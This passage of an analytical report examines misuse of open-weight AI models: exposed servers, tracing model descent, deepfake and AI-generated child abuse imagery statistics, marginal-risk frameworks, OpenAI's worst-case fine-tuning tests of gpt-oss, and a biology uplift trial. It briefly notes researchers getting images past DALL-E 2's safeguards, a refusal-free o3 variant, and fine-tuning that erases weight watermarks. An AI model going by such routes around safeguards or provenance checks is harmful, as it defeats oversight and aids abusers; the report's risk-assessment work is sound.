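Strangers can use many of these servers without logging in. Someone who wants thousands of fraudulent emails can generate them on another person's computer, and the owner pays for the electricity. Over 48% of the servers also advertised that their models could use other software, so an outsider might be able to make them do more than write text. SentinelLABS describes these dangers as possibilities and does not report observing any misuse. If someone did misuse a server, the person responsible for that server could be hard to find, since the researchers could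 not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method.

### Tracing a model's descent

When an altered model turns up on a hub or in a criminal investigation, it would help to know which model it came from and who changed it. Uploaders who want others to find their work usually name the model they started with. This is the main reason Garcia and colleagues could identify the original developer's country or region for all but 6.3% of their 12,360 repositories. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the name out or give a false one.

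A developer can prepare for this by putting a watermark in the weights before release. This kind of watermark identifies the model itself, unlike the labels on generated text and images. The developer may train the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights that a later test can detect. Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. People routinely make these changes when they share models, so a watermark may disappear even when nobody is trying to remove it.

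Researchers can also compare the weights of two models directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an altered version still resembles its parent, whereas two models trained separately from scratch don't resemble each other. Statistical tests can detect the resemblance, and researchers can repeat them across many models to reconstruct a family tree without relying on what uploaders say. One such test takes little compute to run on a single pair.

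The difficulty is the number of pairs. To look for descendants of one model among the 2,669,509 repositories of February 2026, a researcher would need about 2.7 million comparisons. To compare every repository with every other:

2,669,509 × 2,669,508 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.6 trillion

Researchers could reduce this by first sorting models by size and design, but Casper and colleagues still think current methods can't map the whole hub, especially as thousands of new models may be added in a day.

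At this scale, if a test wrongly matched just 0.1% of unrelated models, a search for one model's descendants would produce nearly 2,700 false matches. If the model had 300 real descendants, about nine out of ten matches would be wrong. A hub could use such a test to choose which models to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for deleting models automatically.

Some kinds of descent are hard to detect. Most methods assume that a model has one parent, but a merged model has several, and researchers can't yet reliably measure how much each contributed. Someone can also train a new model on the answers of an old one, and the two models' weights may then have nothing in common. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that works without access to the weights and might help here. People can also deliberately disguise a model's origin, a problem that researchers have barely studied.

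A third approach is for developers to prove how they trained a model. Cryptographic methods can produce a proof that, for example, the developer left out certain harmful data, and anyone can verify it without seeing the data. The calculations for a large model would currently cost far too much. Such proofs would also mainly help honest developers, because someone who makes a model for fraud has no reason to supply a proof.

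Casper and colleagues examined technical reports and model cards for leading open-weight language, image and video models, and found no mention of any technique for tracing copies. Some developers may use one without saying so. Tse and colleagues think imperfect tracing is still useful because it makes anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators afterwards. But investigators must first obtain the model, or at least be able to query it.

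## Harm in communities that use downloaded models without oversight

People who run downloaded models in a community get altered versions made by others, help when something doesn't work, requests for particular content, and approval for producing it, none of which they would have alone. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, monitors such communities on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes members sharing models and collections of training images, in threads that sometimes attract tens of thousands of views. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that members enthuse about how easily they can produce child sexual abuse material.

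A company that provides hosted access to a model may notice misuse and report it, as Anthropic has done. In a group that exists to make illegal images, nobody is responsible for reporting misuse, and a member who reports the others risks incriminating themselves.

### What outsiders can see

Communities around downloaded models vary a lot in how visible they are.

| Setting | What outsiders can see | Who could report or stop misuse |
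|---|---|---|
| Open forum with moderators | Posts, advice and shared images | Moderators, other members, the site's owner |
| Permissive hub | Models, descriptions and download counts | The hub and the firms that process its payments |
| Closed chat group or hidden forum | Nothing, unless they get in | An infiltrator, or a member who talks |
| Lone user | Nothing | Someone who finds the device or receives the output |

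Most communities around local models are lawful. Their members make art, compare hardware or work with documents they don't want to send to a company. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) hand-labelled 15,349 altered versions of two popular families of image models. They found that about 84% were neither openly sexual nor made to depict an identifiable person. The true share is probably lower because some uploaders hide what a model is for, but it would have to be much lower for abuse to be the typical use.

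The same person can use several of these settings. They might ask ordinary questions on a well-moderated forum to learn how to run a model, then download an altered version from a hub and share the results in a closed group, and the forum's moderators would see only the questions.

### Stable Diffusion from 2022

The best evidence of harm concerns image models, and most of it begins with Stable Diffusion. Before that, in April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which could turn a line of text into a nearly photographic picture. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked certain prompts and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards. However, in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make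 sexual images of particular people.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It supplied a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images, but people who downloaded the model could run it without the filter. The training data came from a huge collection of internet images that included a lot of pornography and, as researchers later discovered, some child sexual abuse material. Within months, according to Kamachee and colleagues, communities had formed to make sexual images of people without their consent, at first mainly celebrities. Other developers then released software for adapting the model to a particular person, which made anyone with photographs online a possible target.

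This kind of abuse predates Stable Diffusion. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, trace it to face-swapping models shared openly since 2017, and count nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that grew up around them. The older tools were less flexible and gave less convincing results. After 2022, app makers could build on much better models, and their customers never had to run a model themselves. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted over 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic sexual images in September 2023 (cited in Kamachee and colleagues). It also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services, with at least a million users. These figures measure interest in the services, but don't show which model each one ran.

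*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) summarises 2023 work on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Thiel and colleagues found that most of this material came from Stable Diffusion models and that hobbyist groups and forums were making it, but that it was still rare at the time.

Later statements are more sweeping. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, call modified open-weight image models the most common tools for generating child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues make almost the same claim, but Casper was also in the update's writing group, so the two claims are hardly independent. Casper and colleagues cite IWF and the study by Hawkins and colleagues, who state that their method did not identify any child sexual abuse content. The claim therefore depends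 mostly on what IWF's analysts have seen, not on a measured share of the material. It is probably right, since those analysts are among the few people who can legally examine this material.

In November 2022 Stability AI published its next release, Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering adult content out of the training data. Users complained that the model was useless for sexual images. The company released SDXL in July 2023 without saying whether it had filtered the training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted altered versions of each generation on Civitai, which allows a rough comparison.

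| Generation | Versions tagged as explicit | Explicit versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 1.x has about 200 times as many explicit variants as 2.x, but the last column suggests that filtering had a smaller effect than that. Dividing one column by the other gives around 76,000 adapted versions of 1.x and only 930 of 2.x, so people hardly adapted 2.x for anything. Among the versions they did make, explicit ones were two to three times less common than for the other generations. The low number of adaptations and the lower explicit share are hard to separate, since some users abandoned 2.x because it wouldn't produce explicit images. Either way, people who wanted such images mostly kept the old version, which Stability AI could no longer withdraw, and moved to SDXL when it arrived, rather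 than retraining 2.x.

### Deepfake models on public hubs

Deepfakes are realistic synthetic images, video or audio of identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues set out to count the downloadable models made specifically to produce them. They first collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. In an initial check, they found that almost all of these models were meant to produce photographic likenesses of real people.

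There were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each. The count began in November 2022, when Civitai launched, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model that was easy to adapt. A few very active people supplied much of the collection. One account had uploaded 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Money seems to have been a minor motive, at least on the site itself, since tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500.

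"Celebrity" was a loose label. Over 1,000 of the models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

In the second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues looked at versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out models with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the rest. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions were for making deepfakes. About 96% of these depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of the deepfake versions and Hugging Face hosted 197.

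Few uploaders openly advertised sexual use. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found that the rule covered the sample images on a model's page and did not clearly cover the model itself. An uploader could therefore display modest pictures and only hint at the model's sexual use. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude". Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many people used the models to make sexual images.

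The study measures the supply of tools. Fifteen million downloads could have led to far more than fifteen million images or far fewer, because some people never use the models they download and others make thousands of images with one. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced. They also saw only public models. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops closed image models, during the study, but other people can repeat the counts from public records.

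Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photographic images of minors. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month. So a permissive hub can enforce a rule when its operators choose to. Because these models are blocked or removed, researchers who study public hubs will see very little of the worst use.

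### Video models

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. They started with ten model families that had over 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no usable counts. They used six Reddit forums, three general and three explicit, as well as Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models to escape its moderation. For each family, they compared its share of explicit search results with its share of ordinary ones.

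Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was prominent everywhere.

| Search | Wan's share of ordinary results | Wan's share of explicit results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 16% | 40% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% |

Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for another 46% of the explicit results on Reddit, bringing the two families' total to 86%. This supports the claim that a small number of models dominate. The evidence that people choose Wan particularly for sexual content is less consistent. Wan's share of explicit results on Reddit was more than twice its share of ordinary ones, but on Civitai nearly everyone who made video of any kind used it.

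Most importantly, Kamachee and colleagues counted explicit content in general and treated it as a proxy for sexual deepfakes. Explicit videos may depict invented adults or people who agreed to appear, and a search result may be a question or a complaint. The proxy is reasonable for ranking models, since the same abilities produce both kinds of content, but it can't be used to count victims.

The developers had published little about preventing such use. None of the ten reported testing what their model would do after someone fine-tuned it for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten for details and got one brief reply.

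They also checked Grok Imagine, a hosted video generator from Elon Musk's xAI that deliberately allows some sexual content. In November 2025 it made up 12.7% of the explicit discussions in their Reddit sample, a little over half its share of the ordinary discussions. A month later, users began asking Grok's image editor to sexualise photographs of real people, and at the peak it produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. A hosted model with weak controls can do serious harm, but xAI could still restrict it, and partly did so after the backlash. Outsiders could also count the images because Grok was posting them publicly on X. Nobody could have made a similar count of images from models run privately.

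### What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures identify

The IWF announced in autumn 2026 that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the totals at 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was 2.8 times the 2025 rate.

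In 2025, the IWF dealt with 491 reports that contained realistic AI-generated material, up from 193 in 2024, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Those reports led it to 8,029 criminal images and videos. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one in 640 involved realistic AI-generated material.

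The number of AI-generated videos IWF assessed rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and news reports led with that increase. The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third. IWF assessed 15,036 AI-generated items over the two years, about 7,000 in 2024 and 8,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2024 items were stills, compared with about 4,600 of the 2025 items. This fits IWF analysts' report that people were switching from images to video. The half-year figure for 2026 indicates that stills have since risen well above their 2024 level.

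Few of these figures identify open-weight models as the source.

| IWF finding | Does it identify open-weight models? |
|---|---|
| 491 reports in 2025, up from 193 | No |
| 3,443 videos in 2025, up from 13 | No, though IWF thinks new open-weight video models may have contributed |
| 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 | No |
| 202 models on one dark-web forum in December 2025 | Yes, in that people were sharing the models themselves |
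| Forums that forbid members to use hosted tools | Yes, for those forums |

The last two findings are the most useful for judging what private runs add. Offenders had made some of the 202 models to reproduce the likenesses of known victims, child actors and other children in the public eye. IWF has also found free models that offenders trained on images of a woman whose abuser photographed her as a young child. She is now in her twenties, and people she has never met can generate new images of her abuse. This harm can continue without further physical abuse of a child, and deleting the generated images won't end it while people still have the model.

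IWF reports that some forums ban members who try to make such material with hosted services, including Grok Imagine. Members worry that a company could keep records and connect the activity to them. IWF calls open-source systems, meaning downloadable ones, the "tool of choice" for these offenders. This is rare direct evidence about motive, because the offenders choose tools that IWF believes are still months behind hosted ones in quality, and say they do so because the tools lack oversight. But the evidence comes from people cautious enough to use the dark web, and less careful offenders may well use whatever app is easiest.

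IWF's totals also depend on where its analysts look, and they may look harder when a new kind of material appears. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* adds that creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child, so a few prolific people can noticeably change a year's figures. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Kamachee and colleagues point out that these include grooming guides and nudifying apps. The reports don't identify the models either.

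### Text models

The evidence for text models is much weaker, and varies with the kind of harm.

Kilcher's GPT-4chan bots are a documented case of harassment with a privately run model. But this is only one case, and the public knows about it because Kilcher made a video. A harasser with the same equipment would have good reason to keep it secret.

Sexualised chat characters of minors have also been documented, but not traced to open-weight models. In 2025 IWF found companion sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside them. Members of the public had reached the sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Visitors use the sites as hosted services, and IWF does not identify the models behind them. An operator could run a downloaded model on a rented server, with no outside AI provider to notice the conversations.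 An operator could also pay for access to a commercial model and disguise the purpose, as the dating-app studio in Anthropic's report did.

People have built AI tools for fraud and hacking. Casper and colleagues mention text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and Garcia and colleagues found GitHub projects that appeared to be for hacking or fraud. Neither finding establishes that anyone lost money or data as a result. State use is better documented, because the Malian surveillance platform described in Anthropic's report runs on local models.

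Extremist groups could plausibly use downloadable models. A group that wanted propaganda in the style of /pol/, for example, could have used GPT-4chan or made its own model. But Kilcher ran his experiment to attract an audience on YouTube, and it does not show whether extremists have used such models.

The contrast with images may partly be because people recognise the two kinds of content differently. A woman who sees a sexual image of herself that no one photographed knows it is fake. Someone who receives a threatening message has no comparable way to tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and may not care.

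### Why private use biases the record

Harm from private runs usually becomes known in one of three ways: someone publishes the output, the police seize a device, or a member of a group talks. The number of cases on record is therefore

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that a case surfaces

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and the provider catches 30% of them, while another 1,000 misuse downloaded models and 2% are discovered. The record will contain 300 cases involving the hosted model and 20 involving downloaded ones. Someone who looked only at the record would conclude that hosted models were fifteen times as dangerous, although the same number of people misused each kind.

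The percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is fairly certain. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence. The charity can't see models kept on offline devices or shared through encrypted networks, and it expects the true number of models for making abuse material to be significantly higher than the number it can find. Hawkins and colleagues also say their results are probably a small part of the whole.

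The record also overrepresents people who sell images, post them widely or target someone who complains, compared with people who are careful. In 2023, 20 girls in Spain came forward as victims of nudifying apps, and investigators connected 11 boys with making or circulating the images. The boys had spread the images among people who knew the girls. If they had kept the images on their own phones, the girls would probably never have known.

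The person in an image has no control over whether it stays on its maker's computer, though she may suffer nothing that she is aware of if it does. For child sexual abuse material, most of the law makes no exception for images kept private. British law forbids making it by any means. In the United States, one district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, but not its production. IWF argues that viewing the material also makes offences against children more likely, citing a 2021 survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. That survey was not about AI and can't establish that viewing caused the contact, but it makes the idea of a harmless private substitute hard to defend.

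Under-reporting is a reason to expect more cases than the record contains, but it doesn't show how many more, so someone could cite it to support any figure. For text models in particular, a short list of cases is consistent with either a lot of hidden misuse or very little.

Surveys of possible victims can detect harm even when nobody has found the images online. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced one in some way. These percentages imply far more images than IWF has assessed. The surveys still miss victims who don't know about the images, and teenagers usually can't tell which model a classmate's app was running. Police could learn more by recording whether devices seized for unrelated reasons contain models that make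 such images, because this would include owners who hadn't come to their attention by sharing AI images.

### Hubs, payment firms and police

In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the change to new regulations and pressure from payment processors, one of which had cut the site off. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to people making sexual deepfakes. Years of criticism had not led to a ban, but pressure from payment firms did, because Civitai needed them to stay in business. These firms have no such influence over free forums, and sellers of abuse material on the dark web often take cryptocurrency instead.

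Some of the activity moved to Hugging Face, where users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models in an organised effort to save them. The company's policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months after people asked for them to be removed.

Not all of the models moved there. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 deepfake models on Civitai five months before the ban, so the 5,000 are at most one in seven. Others remain on the archive site and on people's own computers. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that uploaders often use as coded references to sexual deepfakes or child abuse, and got over 29,000 results. Many of the terms also have innocent meanings, so this is weak evidence of how much remained. These counts don't show whether people made fewer images after the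 ban.

Kamachee and colleagues think that making models harder to find helps even when copies survive, because many offenders are teenagers with little skill. In South Korea, where students circulated sexual deepfakes across more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Kamachee and colleagues draw a comparison with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but there is no lawful version of a classmate's nude photograph. Still, a boy who wants to humiliate someone on an impulse may well give up if the app is gone.

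Police have had to infiltrate organised groups or wait for their members to make a mistake. In early 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against an international community that shared AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The community had hundreds of members, so most had not been arrested at that point and still had any models they had saved.

South Korea responded to the school cases by making it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes as well as to make them. In Britain, a bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026 would apply to the models themselves, making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator for producing child sexual abuse images. Police who find such a model on a seized computer could then bring charges even if the owner had deleted every image, though they would still need a reason to seize the computer.

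## How much risk one more release adds

Some of the people who make illegal images with a downloaded model could have made them with another model, with Photoshop or by paying for an app. Others would have given up. A release adds to the harm only if it changes what people do, so to estimate its effect one has to compare two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

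The second quantity is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had not released the weights. The added risk can be negative if the model helps people protect themselves more than it helps attackers.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method borrowed from computer security, where analysts ask who might attack a system and how. Their co-authors included Percy Liang, who had circulated the statement against GPT-4chan, and people from Hugging Face, Meta and EleutherAI, which all had an interest in open release. The table lists the method's six steps and applies each to GPT-4chan, with automated abuse on web forums as the threat.

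| Step | What the analyst has to do | GPT-4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Name the misuse, who would do it and with what resources | One person with a good home computer and some programming skill floods a forum |
| Existing risk | Estimate the risk without open models | People already post a lot of abuse by hand, and simple programs can repeat insults |
| Existing defences | Describe how society deals with it now | Logins, moderators and blocks on automated posting |
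| Evidence of marginal risk | Show what open models add | Fluent posts that mostly passed as human, but no traced case apart from Kilcher's own |
| Ease of defence | Ask how well defences could adapt | Sites can tighten the same checks, and the model's output could help train abuse detectors |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the estimate depends on | Nobody can see private use, and GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public |

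GPT-4chan's marginal risk looks fairly small on this analysis. Forums that block automated posting do so regardless of which model wrote the text, and the rest were already open to abuse from cruder programs. The fourth row is the weakest because it depends on evidence that people don't leave when they run the model privately.

In the fourth step, analysts can also choose a different comparison, such as hosted access to the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe, and say analysts should check how well the provider's safeguards work.

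Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk for two threats. They judged it low in early 2024 for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, no one was known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented, because a fine-tuned model let someone with no expertise make such images of a chosen person, often on a phone or laptop.

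They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they don't by themselves show that open models increased it.

### Does the harm have to be unique?

Kilcher was right to ask Oakden-Rayner for a comparison with existing tools. But he asked for a harm that was impossible without GPT-4chan, and a release can add risk even if the harm was already possible without it.

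Suppose 100 people want to run an abusive bot. Ten of them would go to the trouble of fine-tuning GPT-J, and 25 would use a model that someone had already fine-tuned. Publishing the finished model therefore leads to 15 more bots, but Kilcher's test would put the added harm at zero because GPT-J could have powered all of them. The test would also find no added harm from many sexual deepfakes, since a patient person with Photoshop could have made them. Kapoor and colleagues, however, treated ease of use as a large part of the added risk from such deepfakes.

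So a ready-made model can add risk by saving work. Downloading GPT-4chan spared people the training, but they still needed to write a bot program, because Kilcher hadn't released his. Someone who couldn't program would therefore have gained almost nothing unless another user shared a bot. With image models, other people soon wrote apps that let teenagers with no technical skill use them.

Kilcher also wanted a harm that had already happened. Nobody has traced one to a downloaded copy of GPT-4chan, and the weight of that fact depends on how likely anyone was to trace it. Take two possibilities that seem equally likely at first: the copies led to 20 harassment campaigns, or they led to none. If investigators had a 2% chance of connecting each campaign to the model, they would miss all 20 with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The empty record then lowers the probability of the 20 campaigns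 from 50% to:

0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 1) ≈ 40%

If there had been 20 campaigns and each had a 30% chance of being traced, the probability of missing all of them would be about 0.08%, so the lack of a known case would practically rule out that many campaigns. For anonymous text, the chance of tracing a campaign is probably much nearer 2%, so the lack of a known case should make someone only slightly less worried. Kilcher's critics can't conclude much from it either.

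### Small increases and moving baselines

A harder problem for Kilcher's argument is that anyone can repeat it. GPT-4chan added little because GPT-J was available, and the next developer can cite GPT-4chan. If each release raised the expected harm by 5% over the level before it, 20 releases would multiply it by:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

No single developer would have reported an increase of more than 5%.

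How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. In the second step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, an analyst estimates the risk without any open models, a baseline that doesn't change as developers release more of them. A developer deciding about one model usually compares it with the open-weight models people already have, so the baseline changes with each release. Both comparisons are legitimate. The fixed baseline suits a government considering open release in general, and the changing one suits a developer that can't take back anybody else's model. It is a mistake to conclude that open release in general adds little risk because each new model added little to the risk from earlier ones.

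A similar difficulty arises when developers act at the same time. Suppose two companies are each about to publish a model with the same dangerous ability, and the expected harm is 100 if either or both publish. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing if the other company publishes, even though the two releases together add 100. A company that held back alone would not reduce the expected harm, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can reveal a need for coordination without bringing it about.

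DeepSeek uses both kinds of comparison in a policy it published in December 2026. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company can release a model after its ordinary checks if the model is weaker than the best open ones, but faces much stricter conditions if the model matches the best closed ones in a dangerous field.

The calculation of 5% increases doesn't apply to a model that is no better than those already available. A fraudster who has one capable model gains very little from a second with the same abilities, and having 20 such models is little better than having one. This is a good reason not to count every release as a new danger, and it probably applies to most of the millions of repositories on Hugging Face.

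But a new model counts as "no better" than existing ones only if it is also no cheaper, smaller or more convenient to use. The UK AI Security Institute compared the costs of several models in a July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A new open-weight model that offered a similar saving over older ones would add risk even if its abilities were the same, particularly from attackers who need thousands of attempts.

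### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models

A small increase in risk is a small problem for most fraud or abuse, but even a slight increase in the probability of a biological attack that could kill very large numbers of people may be too much. As part of its worst-case tests of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared altered versions of gpt-oss with models that people could already use. Wallace and colleagues explain that the company treated this comparison as more important than in earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights.

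The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch. For the hosted model, they used a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse requests, as an upper limit on what someone could get by evading a hosted model's safeguards. For the open-weight models, they used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results on OpenAI's own biology tests.

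| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how of a laboratory | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Better than all three |

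The altered gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four further tests. The altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had classed o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known threat.

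Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. If anything, they overstated the addition, because they did not alter the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, as a determined attacker could have done to improve them.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because OpenAI can ban somewho misuses o3, which it can't do with a downloaded model, so equal scores don't mean equal risk. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it helps that SecureBio was involved and that OpenAI published enough for critics to see what it had left out.

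The conclusion is also out of date. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, DeepSeek R1-0528 142.2 and o3 147.3. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology specifically. Even so, within nine months of the gpt-oss release, people could download a model that was probably more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had used as its ceiling. A developer can't rely on the 2025 study to justify releasing such a model.

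### A trial in a real laboratory

A model may do well on written biology questions without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public experiment on this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

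The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results leaned towards the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

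The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the central laboratory tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group thought less of the models' help by the end than at the beginning.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate increase in what novices could do.

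The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial comes closer to private use of a downloaded model than to ordinary hosted access. But the trial compared having AI help with having none, while one more open-weight release adds only the help that people could not already get from other models, which may be a small part of the total. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from a model than they did.

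A factor of 1.42 could still be alarming, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplied the chance of an attack by 1.42, the trial's estimate for success on a typical task, expected deaths would rise by 420 a year. Across the trial's range, the change would be between 260 fewer deaths and 1,620 more. There is no good reason to think the factor for attacks equals the factor for tasks, because an attacker would face many obstacles outside the laboratory. Even if they were equal, the range is too wide to show whether expected deaths would rise or fall.

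Newer models may help more than the ones Hong and colleagues tested between June and August 2025, because both hosted and downloadable models have improved a great deal since then. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to learn whether the result still holds.

### How far open-weight models trail the leading ones

If the strongest models are closed, an open-weight release often gives people private access to capabilities they could already use under supervision. The delay between the closed release and the open-weight one therefore affects how much risk the latter adds. Researchers measure this delay by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their release dates.

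| Measure | Delay | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The four-month figure is Epoch AI's average since January 2026 and corresponds to eight points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months, or seven points.

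AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders that an attacker would meet on a well-protected network.

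The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, so it appeared to be closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI's figures for general capability and cybersecurity also differ by two or three months, and AISI warns readers not to generalize its results to other abilities. A four-month lag in general capability is a poor guide to how close open-weight models are to the frontier in biology.

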